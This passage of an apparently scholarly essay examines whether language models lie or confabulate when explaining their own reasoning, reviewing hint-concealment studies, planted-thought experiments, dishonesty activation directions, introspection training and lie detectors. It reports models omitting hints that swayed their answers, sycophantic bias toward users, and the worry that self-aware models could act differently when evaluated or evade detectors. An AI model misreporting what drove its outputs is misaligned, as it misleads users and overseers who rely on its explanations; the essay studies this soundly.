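The argument shows that the content of the planted thought affects the explanation, except where models might have guessed the plausible reasons. It doesn't show that the model represents the thought as the cause of its list and then suppresses this. Models are trained to avoid hateful statements, so a model might start from the reasons in its trace, assign a very low probability to saying "I hate humans" next, and produce something milder. The content of the thought would then affect the reply without the model having any belief about what caused the omission.

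One of Hao and colleagues' case studies counts somewhat against this explanation. When they put a hateful instruction to avoid Abraham Lincoln in the user's message instead of the trace, DeepSeek-R1 later said it had left him out because the user told it to, without repeating the hatred. When the instruction was in its trace, it could similarly have said it had decided beforehand to leave Lincoln out, but it talked about historical themes instead. So a reluctance to say hateful things is not enough to explain what it did, unless the model is also reluctant to attribute such a motive to itself.

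Another possible explanation is that the extreme thought is a bad reason for leaving out Einstein. Hatred of humans doesn't explain a list that omits him but includes Marie Curie and Niels Bohr, whereas the misuse of Einstein's name at least applies to him in particular. Choi thinks people usually want a justification. A model looking for one would find the plausible thought useful and the extreme one useless, and it could easily give a stock reason instead, such as a focus on applied science. It would then disclose the plausible thought more often even if it had nothing to hide.

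If models concealed embarrassing causes, they should hide embarrassing hints more often than innocent ones. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives mixed evidence. It covers 10,506 cases in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. The trace-only pattern occurred in 62.7% of cases where the hint offered unauthorised or leaked information, compared with 38.7% where it gave a professor's opinion, which fits concealment. But the rate was even higher, at 72.2%, for hints about being consistent with an earlier answer, which are hardly embarrassing.

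These figures come from a search for keywords, some as general as "source" and "pattern", so a match doesn't always mean that the model acknowledged the hint. Final answers are also much shorter than traces and leave out most of what is in them. Young suggests that the difference comes from training rather than an intention to deceive.

In *Lie to Me*, Young cites an older result that is harder to explain by embarrassment. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Embarrassment would explain this only if the model found accepting help more shameful than mentioning a harmful hint.

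Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test for reluctance to use certain words, they could list several possible causes and let the model pick one by letter, or ask it to explain another model's list with the same hateful trace. If it gave the true reason for the other model's omission but not for its own, reluctance to use the words would not fully explain its answers. To test whether the extreme reason is simply a bad explanation, they could plant a shameful reason that singles out Einstein, such as a grudge against him, and an innocent one that applies to everyone on the list. If disclosure still depended on whether the reason was shameful, the evidence that the model withholds knowledge would be much stronger.

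### Activity along a "dishonest" direction

Hao and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations for each of three traits, much as Lindsey had found a pattern for "bread". They then measured how closely the model's activations lined up with each direction while it explained its omissions. Under extreme thoughts, the highest values were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. The team says these patterns show that the model's failure to disclose is systematic.

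The values mean little without a baseline, and the paper doesn't report how strongly the same directions activate when the model gives an honest explanation, such as why it left a minor physicist off an ordinary list. "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" sounds like a complaint, and a polite reply to a complaint might well activate a direction for sycophancy even if the reply is true. A planted thought about hating humans, if the model could still read it, might also activate a direction for evil even if the model isn't evil.

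The dishonesty values do not support the argument from selective disclosure. The maximum value was 0.41 for both kinds of thought, although Qwen3-8B disclosed the plausible ones 14 times as often. Each maximum comes from a single question, so the comparison is rough. Qwen3-8B's disclosure rates also look the most like those of a model that had no access to its trace.

A more informative experiment would compare true and false explanations of the same omission, matched for tone and length. If the dishonesty direction were more active during the false ones, and the difference disappeared when researchers removed the trace, the model would seem to be detecting a conflict between its explanation and something it had read. Researchers would still need to show that the conflict was with the cause of the list, since the model might equally be detecting that it had contradicted a sentence in its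 notes.

### Denial and prediction

A better way to test whether a model knows that a hint changed its answer is to ask it a different question that depends on the same fact. A model that believes the hint changed its answer from (B) to (C) should expect to answer (B) without the hint. It might admit this when it has no reason to defend its answer, even if it denies the influence to a user.

Without special training, models can be poor at such predictions. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the race and gender of the person concerned. They also recorded each model's decisions with these details removed, and measured all decisions by the log odds of "yes" against "no". GPT-4.1's decisions with the details included differed from its decisions without them by 3.85 on average. When the researchers asked it to decide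 as it would have without knowing the person's race and gender, the difference grew to 9.24.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether specific changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour. They then showed the models new questions with hints and asked, "If the hint were removed from the prompt, would your answer change?" The models did much better than they had before training, and as well as or nearly as well as the larger Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts. But their predictions showed no sign of privileged access. When the team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

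Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found more reason to think that such predictions can depend on a model's own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers to exam questions would change if a hint were removed. The replies it was trained to give were based on its earlier behaviour, but that behaviour drifted during training. On new questions where the old and current behaviour called for different replies, the model's predictions matched its current behaviour 79% of the time.

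The team also copied activations between questions. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its prediction too, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because the model processes the same question in both cases. A comparison model whose predictions did not follow its current behaviour still had a correlation of 0.53. The higher figure suggests that the answer and the prediction shared more of their processing, but it doesn't show that the model had a belief about the hint's influence when it first answered.

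None of these studies paired a model's denial that a hint influenced it with its prediction of what it would have answered without the hint. To do this, researchers could use questions that the model nearly always answers one way with a hint and another way without it, along with questions that it answers the same way with or without a similar hint. After each answer, they would continue two copies of the conversation. In one, a user asks whether the hint affected the answer. In the other, a researcher explains that only accuracy matters and asks whether the answer would have been different without the hint, and what it would have been.

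Looking only at cases where the model denies any effect to the user, the researchers could calculate

hidden knowledge = P(predicts a change | hint mattered) − P(predicts a change | hint did not matter)

A model scores zero if it always predicts a change or never predicts one. If it predicts a change in 80% of the cases where the hint mattered and 20% of those where it didn't, it scores 0.6. When it predicts a change, the researchers should also check whether it names the right alternative.

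A high score might not show that the model knew of the influence when it denied it. When the researcher asks for a prediction, the model might work through the question again, get (B), and notice that this differs from its earlier answer. It would then have formed the belief after the split, in the copy of the conversation where it was asked for a prediction, and might never have held it in the copy where it denied the influence. This is Stich's problem that asking about a belief can create it.

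To deal with this, the researcher could first ask for the prediction in a message that the user can't see, then continue the same conversation until the user asks about the hint. If the model had just predicted that it would answer (B) without the hint, that prediction would be available to it when it told the user that the hint made no difference. If the model had made no such prediction but still scored well in the split version, researchers could look for an internal state during the denial that distinguished cases where the hint mattered from cases where it didn't, and test whether changing this state changed the model's predictions.

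Lying doesn't require privileged access, so a model might be lying even if an outside model could predict just as well from the transcript, as in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. A man who works out from his bank statements that he spends more when tired believes this as firmly as if he had felt it happen, and he can lie about it.

Christian and Mazor came close to this situation when they asked models to settle disputes between a user and another person. They showed each model the verdict of a copy of itself that didn't know which person was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted this verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased towards users. The models could see the blind verdict when they overruled it, but nobody then asked them whether the user's identity had played any part. If a model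 had been asked and had falsely said no, that would be a much better candidate for a lie than a failure to mention a hint.

A poor score would not show that the model was unaware of the influence. A juror may know that a gruesome photograph swayed her but not know how she would have voted otherwise. The researcher should therefore first ask whether the answer would have been different, and then what it would have been.

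## What follows if there is no such belief, and whether training could supply one

A hint or a planted thought is a sentence that the model can read, but nothing in the conversation about 36+59 described how Claude 3.5 Haiku had added the numbers. There is little evidence that it had any belief about its method. If it had none, its explanation that it carried the 1 was not a lie on the traditional definition.

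Some philosophers use a weaker definition of lying, on which people can lie by saying something they don't believe, even if they don't believe it's false. A model with no belief about its own arithmetic doesn't believe that it carried a digit, so its claim that it did might be a lie on this definition.

### Lying without a contrary belief

Some definitions of lying allow a speaker to lie without believing that the statement is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Carson holds that people lie when they make a false statement that they believe to be false or probably false, in a context where they thereby warrant its truth, meaning that they at least implicitly promise or guarantee it. They must also not believe that they aren't warranting it. But Carson suggests that, instead of believing the statement to be false or probably false, it may be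 enough for the speaker not to believe it. Seana Shiffrin counts people as liars if they are agnostic about something and assert it without qualification, and Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe".

These definitions are plausible for people. Suppose a car dealer tells a customer that a car has had one owner. He hasn't looked at the papers and has no opinion either way. Many people would call this a lie, but Pepp notes in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems* that Jennifer Saul would call an assertion like this bullshitting. Pepp herself is inclined to think that lying requires something stronger than a lack of belief.

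Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to meet Carson's weaker conditions. Its statement was false if the traced circuit fully accounts for how it got the answer, and we are supposing that it didn't believe the statement. People who ask "how did you get that?" normally expect a true answer, so the context arguably supplies the guarantee. A speaker with no view about whether it is giving a guarantee meets the last condition.

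But a speaking clock that runs ten minutes slow seems to meet these conditions too. It gives callers the wrong time, it doesn't believe what it tells them, they rely on it, and it has no view about guarantees. Carson could reply that a clock doesn't make statements. On a common account, making a statement requires beliefs about what the words mean and an intention that the listener recognise how they are being used. That excludes the clock, but it also excludes the model if the model lacks such beliefs and intentions. A second version of Carson's definition requires the speaker to intend to warrant the statement. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, argues that a liar insincerely invokes the listener's trust, which requires some sophistication about oneself, one's language and one's audience. So definitions that require less belief about the subject matter tend to require more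 of the speaker in other respects.

The weaker condition also has the odd consequence that a model could lie by describing its method correctly, if a lie need not be false. Carson requires a lie to be false but is willing to drop this requirement, and Sorensen's definition doesn't include it. Suppose a model carries when it adds, but describes carrying only because people do. If it has no belief about its method, its correct account would be a lie. Sartre's prisoner also lied while telling the truth, but he believed that what he said was false.

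I think the car dealer seems like a liar because he knows he hasn't checked the car but speaks as though he had. Pepp describes the basis of lying as a conflict between thought and speech, and the dealer has one even though he has no opinion about the car. Clara, who found 95 in her head and doesn't remember her steps, would be in the same position if she noticed this and still presented her account as a memory. A model that has no information about its method, and no sign that this information is missing, has no such conflict.

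It is therefore better to reject the weaker condition as it stands than to accept that the model lied. A narrower version could still be right: agnostic speakers lie if they register that they have no grounds for a claim but speak as though they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku registers something like a lack of grounds when asked about people, since it declines to answer unless the name seems familiar. Nobody has found a similar mechanism for questions about how it added numbers.

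### Speech without regard for truth

Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit seems to fit a speaker with no such belief. He defines bullshit by the speaker's indifference to how things really are. In a passage quoted in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025), he writes that a bullshitter's statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false. His example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers in grand terms to seem patriotic. According to another passage, reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter must misrepresent what he is up to, but need not deceive anyone about the facts or about what he believes.

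Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this to chatbots. They argue that a chatbot's false statements are neither lies nor hallucinations, because both require concern with truth, and a language model is designed only to produce text that looks human-written. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, speech produced without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and tentatively suggest that it may produce the hard kind if its design gives it intentions, since its makers designed it to seem concerned with truth.

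The charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth is doubtful as a claim about everything they write. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking the truth may help a model predict text. That applies to facts such as the capital of France, which most texts get right, but hardly applies to how the model adds numbers. The charge is therefore stronger for self-explanations than for the factual errors that Hicks and colleagues had in mind.

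Fisher (2024) agrees that chatbots do something like bullshitting but thinks Frankfurt's account doesn't transfer easily. Indifference to the truth may be an attitude, which a mindless machine would lack. A machine without intentions may not count as saying anything, just as pebbles that happen to spell "hi" on a beach don't greet anyone. She therefore proposes a kind of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't depend on mental states. It consists of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true.

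On this definition, the fault can be fixed. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. A month later, it answered the same request by saying there was no record of this. The change may not have lasted, since other users still got false stories, but it suggests a possible safeguard. A system could check its claims against outside sources before releasing them, or mark the doubtful ones.

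Self-explanations are harder to check, because no outside source records how the model did a particular sum. Fisher says that a system can stop bullshitting even if its sources are poor, but a textbook on addition has no information about how the model did the sum. The exception is when the model passes a sum to a calculator program. The transcript then includes the call to the calculator, and the model can check its account against that record.

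Researchers could adapt a test suggested by Stokke and Fallis, who describe a speaker as not guided by the truth if the speaker would say the same thing, for the same reasons, whether or not they believed it. Someone who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree only to look patriotic would tell it either way. A model with no belief about its method can't fail this test as it stands, but researchers can ask whether its report would be the same if its method had been different. The proposed experiment in which a model adds the same numbers by two methods would measure this. If the model reported carrying after both, its report would not depend on how it had added.

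Such a result would not rule out a lie. Frankfurt later accepted that bullshitting and lying can overlap. An advertiser who does not care whether a claim is true may also know that it is false, and is then doing both.

The charge also depends on what kind of speech the explanation is. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that an apology isn't supposed to track the truth in the way an assertion is, so Frankfurt's exact charge doesn't apply to it. Something similar may be true of the model's reply about 36+59. If the reply was a worked solution, it was correct, and the model would presumably have written different steps for different numbers. The reply seems to have been produced without regard for the truth only if it is taken as a report about the model.

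Some critics would drop the word "bullshit" altogether. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the critique by Hicks and colleagues has implausible implications, and that it is better to ask what function language models have. He also thinks the term has been counterproductive in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce the harm AI can do. For models' explanations of themselves, "confabulation" conveys most of what matters without suggesting that the model has a careless character.

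### Who is at fault

We blame people who assert things without grounds because they could usually have noticed that they had none and kept quiet. If nothing in a model registers that it lacks information about its own method, the model could not have done the same, and it is hard to see what we would blame it for.

The developer is a better candidate, because it chose how to train the model and how to present it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index", which measures how indifferent a model's statements are to truth. Models scored as more indifferent after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. They also made more statements that were true but misleading, and these became more harmful. The same kind of training could easily affect self-explanations, because a person who reads "I carried the one" will probably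 find it clear and helpful and cannot tell that it is false.

Before anyone had traced how models add, a developer could reasonably claim not to know whether a model's explanations reflected its computation. That claim is harder to make now. How much this matters depends on how people use the explanations. A pupil who wants to see why the answer is 95 gets what they asked for, and nobody has done anything wrong. A loan officer who passes on a model's stated reasons for rejecting an applicant is relying on them to report what decided the case. If the developer sold the model for this purpose, knowing that its explanations were not based on what decided its outputs, the developer is at fault even though nobody lied.

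### Nothing for a lie detector to find

Lie detectors for language models usually check for a conflict between a model's statements and its beliefs, using either its answers, as in the MASK procedure, or its activations. If a model has no belief about its own mechanisms, even a perfect detector would find no conflict, however wrong the model's explanation of them was.

People may wrongly take this as reassurance. If the bank that employs the loan officer ran a perfect lie detector on a thousand of the model's explanations and it never went off, all thousand could still be false. The bank would learn that the model wasn't contradicting its own beliefs, but it wanted to know why the applications failed. An imperfect detector might also go off for an unrelated reason, such as the defensive tone of a reply.

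Penalising dishonesty in training has the same weakness. If the penalty applies only when a model contradicts its own beliefs, it never applies to a model with no belief about its mechanism, so the false account remains. A developer could instead penalise false accounts, but that requires knowing the true ones, and the model may learn only to give accounts that pass the check. For example, if it combines an estimate with a memorised last digit in every training sum, it could learn to say so after any sum, including one it did another way. Its accounts would be right more often but would still not depend on how it did each sum.

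For a model without the belief, the accurate answer is "I cannot tell how I computed that". The model could still help by showing the working taught in school and adding that this is a way to check the answer and may not be how it found it.

Training a model to say "I cannot tell" about everything would make some of its reports false. A model that used a calculator can tell that it did so. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning trace that it had left out Einstein because it resented humanity, and it could easily have hidden that by answering "I cannot tell". Developers would need to find out what a model can tell, perhaps by using Nisbett and Wilson's comparison to test whether it describes its own processing better than an outside observer with the same transcript. Where it does not, it should say that it is guessing.

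### Training models to report on themselves

The alternative is to give models the information they lack. In an early attempt, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model might see the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to give the second letter of the country it would name next. If it would have named "Togo", the right answer was "o". It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

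Before training, the models did about as well at predicting their own behaviour as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of material rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained other models on the same facts about the model being predicted. Llama 70B predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed accordingly.

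A model could do all this without knowing how it reaches its answers. Binder and colleagues suggest that it may silently work out what it would say and then read off the second letter. A model could likewise predict that its answer to 36+59 would end in 5 by doing the sum, without knowing whether it carries the 1. The training also didn't help when the output was long, such as a story, or make models better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

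Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking how models decide. Theirs is the experiment with randomly chosen weights that Singh and colleagues discuss. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each customer cared about five attributes, such as ceiling height, and gave each a random weight between −100 and 100. The customer preferred whichever option had the higher total

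score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is how much the option has of attribute i and ωᵢ is the weight. The models saw 50 choices for each customer but never the weights themselves.

The researchers then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state their weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

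The team then trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80. The models also became better at describing how they chose for new customers, whose preferences had not been trained into them. For these customers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

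This last result is the most promising, because the training helped with preferences it hadn't covered, but it is also the easiest to explain by common sense. Models probably have similar ideas of which cereal Jean Valjean would like, so another model with the same training might have described the first model's weights nearly as well. The team didn't test this possibility in this part of the study, where they compared each model only with itself before the training.

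### Explaining features and interventions

In work that first appeared in November 2025, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what a network's internal features respond to and to predict the results of two kinds of intervention. They got the correct answers for the predictions by carrying out the interventions on the original model.

The first kind replaces some of a model's activations. A model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace its activations at one token, across a block of layers, with those it has when it reads "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what. In symbols, it has to compare

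M(x) with M(x; h(x) ← h(x′))

where x is the sentence about Paris, x′ the one about Rome, and h the activations in question. The second kind removes part of the input. The model gets a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts what it would answer without the hint.

The table shows how often an explainer got the whole prediction right when the model it was explaining was Qwen3-8B.

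| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

With the same training, Qwen was better than Llama at explaining Qwen, especially about hints. The untrained scores are harder to interpret. About half of the hints made no difference, so a model that always predicted no change and correctly reported its own answer would have scored around 50%. The untrained model probably had trouble with the task's format. Still, it predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so its default before training was to predict that hints wouldn't matter.

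Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models on each other's data and found no such advantage. The two studies used different training examples. Li and colleagues also asked only for the next token, which may have helped. A model can perhaps work out a one-letter answer with and without the hint before writing anything out, much as Binder and colleagues suggest. It would then have an advantage in predicting itself even if it had no record of what the hint had done.

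Training also worked quickly on the feature descriptions. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on its own features, while Qwen3-8B, describing the same features, reached 35% of its lower final score. This suggests that Llama already had much of what the task required before training. Its descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better than its training labels did, so it hadn't simply memorised those labels.

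### Self-knowledge or a skill

Before training, the model may already have been familiar with how its own activations encode information. In the feature task, researchers insert the feature directly into the explainer's input and ask what it responds to, so the model doesn't have to notice anything about its own processing. Similar models could share this familiarity, and close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did equally well on its features. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 out of 100 when it had to learn from scratch how Llama-3.1-8B's activations corresponded to its own, and 74.1 when the researchers aligned the two beforehand.

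Plunkett and colleagues leave open how to explain their results. The models may have introspected in some sense, or learning to choose by certain weights may also have disposed them to state those weights correctly.

The fact that a model learned its self-descriptions in training is only a weak objection to calling them beliefs. Children learn to say "I'm tired" from parents who say it for them when they look sleepy. We credit a child with knowing she is tired because she also acts on the information, for example by lying down or asking to go home. Under Stich's idea of free combination, beliefs in general must be usable in this way. A model that believed a hint had changed its answer should trust the answer less, and should apply a new rule about hinted answers to its own case.

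The evidence on whether training could supply such a belief is limited and mixed. The models trained by Binder and colleagues did no better on related tasks, as one would expect if they had learned a narrow skill. Plunkett and colleagues found that training carried over to other preferences, but only to reports of the same kind. Li and colleagues' scores also measure only a model's descriptions, not what else it does with them.

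None of the three studies taught a model to say how it had just reached a particular answer. "I care a lot about ceiling height" states a standing fact about the model, and "without the hint I would say B" is a prediction. Li and colleagues also trained the model to explain a fixed copy of itself from before the training, so strictly it describes an earlier version of itself. In the work by Guo and colleagues, a model's predictions followed its current behaviour as that behaviour drifted, which suggests that training on an earlier copy need not prevent a model from describing its current self.

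Researchers could teach a model to report "I carried just now" by taking the proposed model that adds the same numbers by two methods and training it on examples labelled with the method it used each time. Comparing it with a second model trained on the same examples would show whether the first used anything beyond the transcript. If the first model did better, and its other decisions changed to match, there would be a good case that training had given it a belief about its own computation.

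Training could also make the account true without supplying a belief. Li and colleagues mention that developers could train models to behave as their explanations describe. For example, if a developer taught a model to carry the one when it adds, "I carried the one" would be correct. But if the model had learned the method and the sentence separately, it would keep saying the sentence even if someone later changed the method.

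### What a model could then hide

A model that has true beliefs about its own computation can contradict them. Suppose training succeeds, and a model knows that it estimated the total and looked up the last digit. If it then claimed to have carried the one, it would be lying. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same claim, but as far as anyone can tell, it had no belief that contradicted the claim.

Li and colleagues also worry that systems that better understand how they work may be better at deceiving people, for instance by behaving differently when they are being evaluated. They expect that accurate self-descriptions could also lead people to trust models too much. People will check a model's explanations less often if those explanations usually turn out to be right.

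If training did supply such a belief, honesty tests would begin to work. A detector could find conflicts between what the model believes and what it reports, and training could penalize them, although the penalty might also teach the model to lie in ways that the detector misses. Li and colleagues think that when the stakes are high, researchers should always check self-descriptions against experiments on the model. For arithmetic, researchers would trace the circuit the model uses for some sums that weren't in its self-explanation training, and compare each circuit with the model's account.
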